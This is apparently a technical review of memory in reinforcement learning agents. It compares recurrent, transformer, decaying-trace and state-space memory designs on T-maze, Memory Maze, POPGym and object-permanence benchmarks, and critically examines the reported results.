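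In *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of cutting the learning signal short on a task much like the T-maze. The agent sees a binary cue, then between 1 and 127 uninformative observations, and has to reproduce the cue at the end. It learns from each step as it happens and keeps no record of the past. When the signal went back only one step, returns fell to near zero on chains longer than 16 steps. When the researchers instead carried the exact gradient forward, the same network stayed close to the maximum return up to 48 steps but did worse by 64. This method updates a running tally of how each weight has affected the memory state, so the network can learn without going back through earlier steps.

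Both versions used the same network and differed only in how they computed the gradient, so the difference in their results comes from the learning signal rather than memory capacity. But in an ordinary recurrent network, the forward method's computation per step grows with the fourth power of the number of memory units, so Farr and colleagues used a restricted design in which each unit feeds back only into itself. The tally also goes out of date as the weights change, and the error grew with the delay.

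Elsayed and colleagues remove the need to learn storage. Their network writes every input into memory through fixed random weights, and training mainly changes how it reads the memory. In the T-maze model, this means r is high from the start, so k immediately has a large gradient. They tested the network on a harder T-maze, in which the agent sees several symbols, each paired with a direction, and one of the symbols appears again at the junction. With two, four or eight pairs, the agent chose correctly more than 99% of the time. An agent with another recurrent design chose correctly 84%, 67% and 63% of the time, respectively.

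Some of that gap comes from the storage format, because the new network stores each input with the previous one, which ties each direction to its symbol. A cleaner comparison kept the design the same but made the writing weights trainable. Recall of the first symbol in a sequence then got worse, because the network can't reliably learn what to write from a training signal that goes back only one step. But a network with fixed writing weights can't learn what to erase, and its stored items interfere with each other more as they accumulate.

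### Length of memory and length of credit assignment

A long delay can make a task hard either because the agent needs to remember something from long ago or because an action it took long ago is responsible for the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines how to measure the length of each kind of delay.

The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps needed to determine its next action. The credit assignment length at a given step is the smallest n for which the best action yields a higher expected total reward over the next n steps than any worse action. For a whole task, Ni and colleagues take the largest n that an optimal policy encounters.

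| Task | What the agent has to do | Memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | See the cue at the start, walk to the junction, turn | Whole episode | 1 step |
| Active T-maze | Step back to look at the cue, then do the same | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Passive Visual Match | See a colour, collect apples, go to the same colour | Whole episode | At most 18 steps |
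| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key, collect apples, open a door | Short | Whole episode |

In the passive T-maze, the agent gets a small penalty as soon as it falls behind schedule in the corridor, and the reward for the final turn is immediate, so no action has a delayed effect. The active version starts the agent one cell away from the cue. The agent must first step back to see the cue, and this step is rewarded only at the end of the episode. Key-to-Door requires almost no memory, because walking to the door is right whether or not the agent remembers picking up the key.

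Ni and colleagues trained some agents with an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, and others with a transformer, which can directly access every earlier step in its window. In the passive T-maze, transformer agents succeeded at every memory length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored below the 0.5 that an agent without memory can get by guessing.

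Both kinds of agent failed the active T-maze at 250 steps. The transformer agents could evidently remember for that long, and they reached the junction, so they probably didn't learn that the first step back mattered. Both kinds also struggled with Key-to-Door at 250 steps. Adding layers to the transformer helped at lengths of around 100 but not beyond.

The 1,500-step result depends on the simple setting. Passive Visual Match also requires a long memory and only short credit assignment, but the agent sees images and collects apples during the delay. On this task, transformer agents did slightly better than LSTM agents at memory lengths above 120, but their success rate stayed close to the one in three expected from guessing. The final bonus was a small part of the total reward, so an agent could earn most of the reward by collecting apples and ignoring the colour.

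These definitions count only the agent's actions in the environment. Storing a cue happens inside the network, so a task can have a credit assignment length of 1 and still require the learning signal to travel back through hundreds of memory updates. This probably explains why LSTM agents failed in the passive T-maze. A transformer has a direct connection from the junction to the cue, so the signal can travel back in one step.

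Later work supports this explanation. *Memo* (2025) used a T-maze 2,000 steps long in which the agent could only move forwards until the junction. An agent that repeatedly summarised its past in a recurrent memory took ten times as much training to reach full reward as agents with more direct access to early memories. The long chain of updates therefore slowed learning but did not prevent it.

### Training memory by prediction

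Another remedy is to train storage directly by adding a term λr to the expected reward, so that J = rk + λr. The gradient for storage is then k + λ, which is positive even if the agent never uses the bit. As r grows, the gradient for k grows too, and reward can then train the agent to use the stored bit. Training the network to predict or reconstruct what it sees can supply such a term, because it encourages the network to store information before any reward depends on it.

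Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, built an agent called MERLIN on this principle. At each step it does the following:

- It predicts a compressed description of the present from its memories and its past actions.
- It corrects this description using the new observation, which reduces about 10,000 input numbers to 100 or 200.
- It stores the corrected description as a new row in an external memory, a table that the network can search by content.

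Training adjusts the description so that other networks can use it to reconstruct the current image, the agent's speed, its last action and reward, and any text instruction. Training also penalises the difference between the predicted description and the corrected one. Another network predicts the sum of future rewards, which helps keep task-relevant information in the description. In most tasks, MERLIN later adds to each row a summary of what happened afterwards, so that a landmark is stored with the goal it led to.

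The policy can read this memory but doesn't influence what goes into it. Reward trains only the policy, because the researchers blocked its learning signal from reaching the rest of the system. They compared MERLIN with two agents that learned everything from reward, one with an LSTM and one with both an LSTM and an external memory.

The clearest comparison comes from the children's game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. MERLIN learned an optimal strategy for eight pairs, while the reward-trained agents failed to solve the game. Backpropagation covered all 24 moves of the game, so a short window cannot explain the failure. Memory size cannot explain it either, because the reward-trained agent with an external memory had as many rows as MERLIN. MERLIN also did not use its summaries of later events in this task, so it and that agent differed mainly in how they learned what to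 store.

Another task tested whether the agent stores information that has no value yet. The agent collects apples in a T-maze with a different object in each side room, then collects more apples in a long corridor. It then returns to the maze, where the doors are now closed, and sees one of the two objects in a glass box. It has one chance to choose the room containing that object. The reward-trained agents chose at random. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, even though the delay was longer than its backpropagation window of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds.

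The same short window was enough for a six-minute task in which MERLIN had to remember hidden platforms in three mazes. A window ten times as long improved the results of the reward-trained agent with external memory on a few tasks, but even with much more training, the agent still did worse than MERLIN. The longer window did not help it on the three mazes. At MERLIN's 15 steps per second, a program would need to store about 1.3 million network states to learn across a 24-hour delay by backpropagation.

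Wayne and colleagues also removed parts of MERLIN one at a time. The agent performed worse or learned more slowly without the external memory, the sensory prediction, the reward prediction or the summaries of later events. The descriptions lost information about the goal when predicting reward had too little weight, and about the rest of the scene when it had too much.

### When prediction fails to help

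Dreamer-v3 also trains its memory state by prediction, yet it did no better than random actions on level 8 of the Animal-AI testbed. Training by prediction pushes a network to store a fact only if the fact helps to predict something. In the T-maze corridor, the next image is the same whichever cue the agent saw. MERLIN avoids this problem by storing a description of the cue while the cue is still visible. Predicting images does not teach a network to carry the cue through the corridor in its recurrent state. Predicting the reward at the junction can teach it to do so, even while the agent is still turning at random, but that training signal again has to travel back through the whole corridor.

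Allchin tested this condition by adding an extra symbol to each observation in a machine that counts in fives. When the symbol was pure noise, learning to predict it could not help the network learn the hidden count. When the symbol revealed the count on 10% of steps, agents trained to predict it earned 93% of the best possible reward. Agents that saw the same symbols without having to predict them earned 90%, so most of the improvement came from the better observations. Prediction made a larger difference on sequences longer than those in training, raising the score from 61% to 80%.

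A network may also learn to predict or act well without using its memory. *SmoLSTM* (2026) describes this in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, so the problem is not limited to learning from reward. Responding to the current image is the fastest way to reduce the training error, so the robot learns to ignore its memory. To counter this, the paper hides the whole observation on 15% of steps, which leaves the robot with only its memory, and trains the network to predict how the scene will look 5 and 10 steps ahead.

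The memory that gives the most accurate reconstructions is not necessarily the most useful. *Remember what you did?* (2026), which studies robots handling objects they can only partly observe, found that the memory that worked best for the policy did not give the best reconstructions. A network with limited space can fill it with details that are irrelevant to the task.

A memory trained by prediction also cannot store what the agent never saw. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) trained an agent's memory partly by having the agent reconstruct its observations. The agent solved Passive Visual Match, where the coloured square is in front of it at the start, and the number of episodes it needed hardly changed as the delay grew from 0 to 60 seconds. A similar agent without the reconstruction task did worse.

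In the active version, the agent first has to find the square in a two-room maze. It then collects apples for 30 seconds (450 steps) before choosing a colour. The same agent did only slightly better than chance. It used the colour when it happened to see the square, but it did not learn to look for the square.

Discounting accounts for part of this failure. A discount factor of 0.96 was enough for the passive task, but it reduces a reward 450 steps away to about a hundred-millionth of its value. Raising the factor to 0.998 brings this up to 41%, but the rewards from all the apples then count as well, and their random variation obscures the effect of having looked. Agents with a factor close to 1 learned the task when the apples were worth nothing, learned it slowly when each apple was worth one point, and failed when each was worth five.

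Hung and colleagues solved the task with a method called temporal value transport. When the agent strongly recalls an old memory, the method takes the reward the agent now expects and credits it to the moment when the agent stored that memory, as if the agent had received it then, so the credit skips the apples. The agent learned to seek out the coloured square and, in Key-to-Door, to pick up the key. The method can also credit moments that had nothing to do with the reward. On one of the ordinary tasks, which had no long delays, the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it.

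## How different memory designs keep and replace information

Training determines whether an agent learns to store a fact at all. The design of its memory determines what can happen to that fact afterwards, including how easily a new fact can replace it. Most designs are variations on one update rule, which Le, Do and colleagues (2024) write in *Stable Hadamard Memory* as

$$M_t = C_t \odot M_{t-1} + U_t$$

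Here M_t is a table of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. U_t is what the network writes at step t. C_t sets how much of each old entry the network keeps, so a 1 keeps the entry and a 0 erases it. To read the memory, the network computes a query from the current observation and multiplies the table by it. The designs differ mainly in whether C_t can change with what the agent observes.

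### Gated recurrent networks

An LSTM stores information in a list of numbers called the cell state, c_t:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network computes three gates, with values between 0 and 1, from the current observation and its previous output. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content c̃ is added. The output gate o controls how much of the cell state reaches the policy through the output h.

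Suppose a cell holds +1 for "turn left". In an empty corridor, the network can keep f at 0.999 and i near 0, so the cell retains 95% of its value after 50 steps. When a "turn right" cue appears, the network can set f to 0 and i to 1, so −1 replaces +1 in a single step. The same rule works whether the next cue comes after two steps or ten.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler than the LSTM. It merges the cell state with the output and has two gates instead of three. One gate, z, sets the unit to keep a fraction 1 − z of the old content and add a fraction z of the new, so the unit cannot write without erasing in the same proportion.

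### The gated transformer

A transformer keeps a cache of its internal states from earlier steps and never alters them. To read the cache, it compares the current step with every stored one and takes a weighted average of the stored states, a process called attention. An entry disappears only when it falls outside the window of recent steps that the cache covers. The network can't erase a "left" cue when a later "right" cue replaces it, so it has to learn to give the later cue more weight when it reads the cache.

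*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced GTrXL, a gated transformer. Its gates control how much each layer changes the signal passing through the network within a single step, not what the agent forgets over time. The gates are nearly closed at the start of training, so the policy depends almost entirely on the current observation. The agent can therefore learn behaviors that don't need memory, such as walking, before it learns to use its memory.

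These changes greatly improved scores on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds, where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. After 10 billion steps, a transformer without them scored 5.0, an LSTM 99.3 and GTrXL 117.6.

*Memo* lies between a cache and a recurrent memory. Its network periodically summarises recent steps and keeps all the summaries. On navigation tasks, *Memo* reports a success rate about 5% higher than that of a similar agent that kept rewriting a single summary.

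### Traces that decay

Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, let every memory fade at a steady rate. Their design, FFM, adds each new input to the memory after multiplying the old contents by a fixed table γ:

$$S_t = \gamma \odot S_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\alpha} e^{-i\omega}$$

At each step, the factor with α shrinks each trace and the factor with ω rotates it, so the angle carries information about the trace's age. An input gate controls what the network writes, and further layers turn the traces into input for the policy. Training sets α and ω, which then stay fixed whatever the agent sees. FFM therefore can't erase a cue on demand, and a new cue outweighs an old one only because its trace has shrunk less.

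Morad and colleagues examined the decay rates an agent learned in a game where it must repeat the observation from 32 steps earlier. The policy's memory traces faded to a tenth of their strength after about 32 steps, which suits the game well.

The game belongs to *POPGym* (2023), a collection of 15 partially observable environments with at least three difficulty levels each. FFM's average score across the collection was 0.399, higher than that of the GRU, the best of the earlier designs. Removing decay lowered FFM's score to 0.333, below the GRU's. Keeping decay but fixing its rates during training lowered the score only to 0.390, so having decay mattered much more than learning its rates.

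*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) used an even simpler design, giving PPO two fading summaries of past observations, each with its own decay rate. On tasks that needed a long memory, this worked better than feeding the network its last few observations.

State-space models use much the same principle, with a learned matrix in place of γ:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D u_t$$

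The input u enters the hidden state x through B, A carries the old state forward, and C and D produce the output y. (This C reads the memory and is unrelated to the C_t above.) In the standard form, all four matrices are the same at every step, so the model cannot selectively erase information either. Its advantages are that A starts at a value that preserves a long history, and that the update is simple enough to compute a whole sequence in parallel. In newer "selective" models, the update can depend on the input.

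In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) put a state-space model into Dreamer-v3's world model. The resulting agent, Recall to Imagine (R2I), ran up to nine times as fast as Dreamer-v3. In memory-intensive tasks, the policy needed the hidden state x as input. Learning could fail if the policy instead received the processed output that the world model uses for its predictions.

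### Stable Hadamard Memory

Le and colleagues' own design, Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), makes erasing depend on the input:

$$C_t = 1 + \tanh(\theta_t \otimes v(x_t))$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in another to make a table. Each entry of C_t lies between 0 and 2, so the network can erase, keep or strengthen each part of its memory separately. It writes new content as a table that links a value to a key, and a gate controls how much is written.

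At each step, the design picks the list θ_t at random from 128 learned lists. This makes the factors at different steps less dependent on each other, which helps keep their long products from vanishing or exploding. The random choice may also make erasing less reliable, since the same cue could erase an entry with one list and strengthen it with another.

Le and colleagues tested SHM on Visual Match, the colour-recall task with an apple-collecting phase in the middle. SHM solved it perfectly with apple phases of 250 and 500 steps, while FFM succeeded 77% of the time at 250 steps and 25% at 500. During the apple phase, SHM erased some parts of its memory and preserved the parts that appeared to hold the colour.

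### Replacing a cue in the Endless T-Maze

Visual Match requires an agent to remember one fact despite distractions. To test whether agents can replace what they remember, Shchendrigin and colleagues joined T-mazes end to end. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new left or right cue, which replaces the previous one and disappears after one step. For the rest of the corridor, it sees only how far along it is. An episode counts as a success if the agent turns the correct way at every junction.

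PPO agents with different memories each trained for 2 million steps. In some mazes all corridors had the same length, and in others the length varied randomly from one step up to a maximum. The table gives success rates for some of the settings. "LSTM" refers to the paper's PPO-LSTM agent.

| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
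| Always 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Random, up to 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Random, up to 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM agent succeeded every time and the others almost never did. It also succeeded with numbers of corridors it had not seen in training. After training on corridors of up to 5 steps, it had partial success with corridors of up to 10. FFM handled both more and fewer corridors than in training, but only when their length was fixed. SHM and GTrXL mostly handled only fewer corridors than in training.

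Random lengths are hard for a memory with fixed decay. Suppose a single trace adds up the cues, with +1 for left and −1 for right, and shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If cues always arrive 5 steps apart, the newest one outweighs all the older ones combined as long as the factor is below 0.87. If cues can arrive one step apart, the factor has to be below 0.5 to guarantee this. Even at 0.5, a cue fades to 3% of its strength after 5 steps and to 0.1% after 10. FFM has many traces, so it could in principle do better, but it can't simply clear its memory when a new cue arrives.

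The number of training runs is unclear. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe ten per setting, but for one setting they report a mean success rate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.31. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 cannot produce an error that large, though three can. This matters little for the gap between 1.00 and 0.00, but the intermediate scores are less certain than they look.

### Does learned forgetting explain the results?

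Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM agent does best because its forget gate learns when to discard information. FFM forgets by a fixed rule, and they describe SHM as having no explicit forgetting mechanism. That description is doubtful because SHM's equation can multiply any memory entry by zero, depending on the input. SHM's low scores are therefore evidence against the idea that learned, input-dependent forgetting is enough for an agent to do well.

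GTrXL's results don't fit the explanation well either. It scored about 0.50 in the maze with a single cue, so it struggled even when it had nothing to replace. But it scored 0.61 with ten corridors of fixed length, where guessing would succeed about once in a thousand episodes, so a cache can evidently support rewriting. The longer maze may also have been easier to learn from because its ten junctions give ten rewards per episode.

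Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute GTrXL's failure to remember a single cue to unstable training when rewards are rare. This is plausible, because Ni and colleagues' transformer agents remembered a single cue for 1,500 steps. Parisotto and colleagues also trained GTrXL for 5,000 times as many steps on DMLab-30.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with memory. An agent can see its position, so it needs no memory to walk to the junction and guess, which should succeed half the time in a single corridor. The memoryless agent scored only 0.26 when the corridor length was random. SHM scored 0.04 with three random corridors, below the 0.125 that guessing would give. These agents had apparently not learned to move and turn reliably.

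Training settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each agent and environment, could explain this. All the agents had the same amount of experience, but the LSTM agent had far more opportunity to learn from it. Based on the published values, its weights were updated about 39,000 times, compared with about 2,900 for GTrXL and about 1,500 each for SHM, FFM and the memoryless agent. Its initial learning rate was also six times that of SHM and FFM.

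Comparing recurrent networks gives better evidence that gates help. Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network that has no gates, and tested them with fixed corridor lengths. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths, while the LSTM was best with different lengths. If all three agents shared the same training settings, as seems likely, the gates explain why the GRU and LSTM did better than the plain network.

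However, gates also help the learning signal reach back to the cue during training, so a network without them may fail because it never learns to store the cue. The LSTM's lead over the GRU does not isolate the effect of forgetting either, because the GRU also learns when to erase. A more direct test would fix the LSTM's forget gate at a constant value and change nothing else.

### When a failure is a failure of memory

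Color-Cubes, the other test by Shchendrigin and colleagues, requires an agent to update several facts as it moves around a grid to find a cube of a given colour. The Trivial version has one cube and nothing to update. GTrXL, SHM and FFM all scored 1.00 on it, the memoryless agent scored 0.00, and the LSTM agent scored only 0.52. The LSTM agent's advantage in the T-maze therefore did not carry over even to a version of Color-Cubes that requires only retention.

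The Medium and Extreme versions have three cubes on a 5 by 5 grid, and the agent must find three targets in turn. At each step there is a 30% chance that a cube other than the target jumps to a new position. In Medium, the agent then sees the new positions and colours of all the cubes. In Extreme, it sees only the positions, so it must compare these with what it remembers to work out which cube moved. Every agent scored 0.00 on both versions.

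Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the agents' memories cannot handle tasks that require more than forgetting. But in Medium, a jump gives the agent a complete update every three or four steps on average, so it rarely has to remember the layout for long. The agents may instead have failed because they couldn't learn to complete three searches in a row within 2 million training steps.

The zeros do not show a limit of memory, because Shchendrigin and colleagues did not test an agent that can always see every cube's colour and position. If such an agent also scored zero, memory would not be the obstacle. Tao and colleagues use this comparison to test whether a task is memory-improvable, the criterion for their 2025 benchmark, POBAX.

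For POBAX, Tao and colleagues selected tasks that met the criterion, including mazes, Battleship and a version of the game Crafter that hides the player's inventory. They tested a transformer agent and two recurrent PPO agents, one of which had an extra training term meant to help with missing information. On average over 30 runs, all three did better than an agent without memory and worse than one with more information.

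Tao and colleagues also found that ordinary training settings can change how useful memory appears. In one maze, agents did better when they trained in 256 copies of the environment at once instead of 64, even though they had the same total experience and fewer weight updates. More updates are not always better, so the LSTM agent's 39,000 updates are only a possible explanation for its success. In Battleship, they found that memory helped, whereas the earlier POPGym results had implied that it did not. They attribute the difference to tuning.

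### Scores on Memory Maze and POPGym

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, which tests whether an agent can remember many facts for several minutes. The agent sees a random 3D maze from its own position, and the colour of the image's border indicates which object to find. It earns one point for touching that object, and the border then changes colour. The walls and objects stay where they are, so an agent that remembers the layout can take the shortest path.

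| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA (2022) | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer-v2 (2022) | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with learning during the episode (2026) | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Shortest path with full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

IMPALA uses an LSTM as its memory, which it trains from reward, and has no world model. Both 2022 agents trained for 100 million steps. The human scores come from one person who played ten episodes of each size.

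The original experiments suggest that Dreamer-v2 was limited partly by its training, and that the same kind of memory could hold more than it had learned to store. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained a version to predict where the objects were, information that an agent normally doesn't receive. Its score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11×11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest maze.

The 2026 scores come from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps training its world model and policy during the test episode, so it stores the maze in the network's weights as well as in its memory state. Half of the training data comes from the current episode and half from earlier mazes, which stops the network from overfitting to its first few observations. At the start of the next episode, the weights return to their earlier values.

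The benefit grew as the agent saw more of the maze. After 4,000 steps in the largest maze, the agent earned 53.7% more reward per step than R2I without this extra learning. In a simplified 2D maze, the same amount of extra training on old mazes alone raised R2I's score only from 171.6 to 171.7, while including the current maze raised it to 244.3. The gain therefore came from information about the current maze rather than from extra computation. Remembering this way is slow, with each episode in the largest 3D maze taking about 40 minutes to run.

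R2I beats the human player in the three smaller mazes but not in the largest, even with learning during the episode. The amount of training matters as much as the design here. After 100 million training steps instead of 400 million, R2I scores only 20.3 in the largest maze.

The walls and objects never move, so Memory Maze mainly tests retention. POPGym's RepeatPrevious, the game of repeating an earlier observation, requires constant replacement, because the agent has to add a new item at each step and can discard the oldest. Le and colleagues compared SHM, FFM and the GRU on it after 15 million steps of PPO training. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average scores over three runs were:

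| Version | GRU | FFM | SHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 | 98.4 | 88.9 |
| Medium | −34.7 | −24.3 | 48.2 |
| Hard | −41.7 | −33.9 | −19.4 |

The gated recurrent network did best on the easy version of RepeatPrevious and worst on the other two. An agent in the Endless T-Maze has to replace a single bit, while the medium version of RepeatPrevious requires it to keep 32 items in order and replace them one at a time. Gates may be a good way to overwrite one fact, but SHM's larger table seems more useful when there are many. The ranking of designs in the Endless T-Maze therefore does not hold for every task that requires rewriting memory.

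### Which parts of working memory the tests cover

The tests cover the parts of human working memory unevenly. The single-cue T-maze tests brief retention, and Visual Match adds distraction. The Endless T-Maze tests updating of only one item. RepeatPrevious is close to the n-back task from psychology, in which people compare each item with one they saw a fixed number of items earlier. Its medium version requires remembering far more than the four or so chunks that people can hold.

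POPGym's Autoencode resembles a test in which people repeat a list of digits backwards, but the agent repeats a shuffled deck of 52 cards. SHM scored 49.5 on the easy version, while FFM and the GRU scored below −30. On the hard version, all three scored below −40.

Memory Maze is further from working memory. Its episodes last about 4 to 17 minutes, much longer than the 15 to 20 seconds that people can remember an item without rehearsing it. Remembering the maze is more like long-term spatial memory, although the agent must also track its own changing position. MIKASA-Robo, a set of robot control tasks that Shchendrigin and colleagues list among existing benchmarks, combines recalling hidden properties of a scene with updating them.

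Active manipulation, which Baddeley and Hitch emphasized, is tested the least. Most of these tasks only require an agent to keep, replace or retrieve what it saw, though repeating a list backwards requires some reordering. Color-Cubes Extreme requires more manipulation because the agent has to combine remembered colours with new positions to infer which cube moved. Every agent scored zero on it, so its results cannot yet be used to compare memory designs.

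## Whether agents search for objects they saw being hidden

An agent can solve a T-maze by remembering one arbitrary bit, such as "left", but to find food that has rolled behind a wall, it also has to act as if the food were still there. The largest set of tests for this is O-PIAAGETS, short for Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites. According to *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, it has more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and over 250,000 simpler ones that do not.

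Many of the simpler tasks are controls in which the reward stays in view, which helps researchers interpret failures. If an agent passes the controls but fails when the reward is out of sight, it can evidently see rewards, climb ramps and steer, so it probably fails because the reward is hidden. If it fails both, its failure on the hiding task may have nothing to do with object permanence.

### Three ways to hide a reward

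Voudouris and colleagues used three types of hiding task in their 2024 study. The cup task is the three-wall scene, and its controls have transparent walls or no walls.

In the grid task, the agent stands on a large ramp and watches the reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to go to that hole and drop in. In the controls, the holes are so shallow that the reward stays visible.

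The chick task adapts an experiment on day-old chicks. The agent cannot move while a reward rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and ends up behind a wall or, in the controls, in plain view. In some versions the agent's image goes black while the reward is still midway between the two sides. When the image returns, the agent must work out where the reward went, either from the direction it was rolling or by elimination, for example when only one wall is large enough to hide it.

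An agent without object permanence could solve some of these tasks by following one of two simple rules. The first is to go to where the reward was last visible and search from there. This works in the cup and grid tasks because the reward drops out of sight and stays put. It fails in the blackout versions of the chick task, where the agent last saw the reward in the middle of the arena. The second rule is to look behind the biggest wall. This works in many chick tasks but not in the cup task, which has three walls of equal width, or in the grid task, which has none.

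An agent that follows only one of these rules will therefore do badly on at least one type of task. But an agent could combine them by looking behind the biggest wall whenever it finds nothing at the last place. It could then pass most of the tests without any expectation about hidden objects.

Unlike the cup and grid tasks, a blackout also requires the agent to shift the probabilities in its belief state as the unseen reward keeps rolling.

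### The players and their training

Thirty children aged four to seven played the game in a laboratory with a handheld controller. They started with 11 practice tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked, and then took 38 hiding tests. Each artificial agent faced 4,202 tasks, including 1,830 hiding tests.

Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on five curricula each, which produced ten trained agents.

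| Curriculum | Training tasks | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | All basic tasks | 2 million |
| B | All basic tasks and 300 controls | 4 million |
| C | All basic tasks and all controls | 8 million |
| D | All basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hiding tests | 6 million |
| E | All basic tasks, all controls and 300 hiding tests | 10 million |

The basic tasks require an agent to fetch visible or rolling rewards, climb ramps, avoid red zones and go around walls. For comparison, the researchers ran random agents and a memoryless heuristic agent that could walk around walls. They counted a result as robust evidence of object permanence only if an agent did better than both.

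### Scores with the reward visible and hidden

The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the two PPO agents with the best overall scores. The other three passed less than 5% of every type of hiding test.

| Player | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
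| PPO, A | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO, C | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Dreamer-v3, A | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer-v3, B | 9.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer-v3, C | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer-v3, D | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer-v3, E | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
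| Heuristic agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The grid task gives the clearest result. When the reward was visible, Dreamer-v3 with curriculum C passed 70.4%, about the same as the children's 70.8%. When the reward was out of sight, the children still passed 69.2%, but Dreamer-v3 passed only 5.7%. The memoryless heuristic agent's pass rate fell similarly, from 58.0% to 3.9%.

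This comparison is a little unfair because curriculum C included the grid controls, so some of the drop could come from unfamiliar tasks, such as those with deep holes instead of shallow ones. Curriculum A included neither version of the grid task. Dreamer-v3 still fell from 44.2% to 3.6% and PPO from 28.3% to zero, so unfamiliarity cannot explain most of the drop.

A score of 5.7% means that the agent passed 11 of the 192 hidden grid tests. An agent that walked to a random hole each time would have passed at least 16, even if every test had 12 holes, so forgetting which hole to choose does not fully explain the score. The agent probably often failed to enter any hole in time, as expected if it only approached rewards it could see. This is a guess, because the study does not report the paths that agents took.

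Dreamer-v3 with curricula C and D technically met the researchers' criterion on the grid task, because it scored 5.7%, more than either comparison agent. But its advantage over the random agents was only marginally significant, and the researchers made dozens of such comparisons without correcting for their number.

The cup task shows almost nothing about object permanence in the trained agents. None of them passed more than 6.5% of the controls, while random behaviour passed 12.5%. An agent that can't reach a reward in full view will also fail to reach a hidden one, whether or not it remembers where the reward is.

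Even the children passed only 47.2% of the cup controls, compared with 60.8% on the hidden version, though the difference was not significant. The control figure comes from a single task in the practice round, when the children were still getting used to the controller. Their control scores for the grid and chick tasks come from two tasks each.

Passes on the chick task are hard to interpret. The heuristic agent, which has no memory, passed 48.6% of the hidden tests, probably because walking around a wall often brought the reward into view. Dreamer-v3 passed about half as many with its two best curricula. With curriculum D, it did almost equally well whether the reward was visible or hidden (26.6% and 25.4%). These similar scores may not show object permanence, because the agent had practised on some of the hiding tests and scored far below the heuristic agent in both conditions.

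The children's score of 68.2% is better evidence because it is well above the heuristic agent's, but the study does not report separate results for the blackout versions, the versions that rule out searching at the last visible place. The children's overall scores rose with age, from 67.9% at four to 86.0% at seven, but only three children were seven.

### Was the training too short?

Ten million steps is little training compared with Trrrrr's 70 million. If the 300 hiding tests in curriculum D shared 2 million steps equally, each received about 6,700. The agents trained on curricula A, B and C had no hiding tests in training, so they had little incentive to learn to search.

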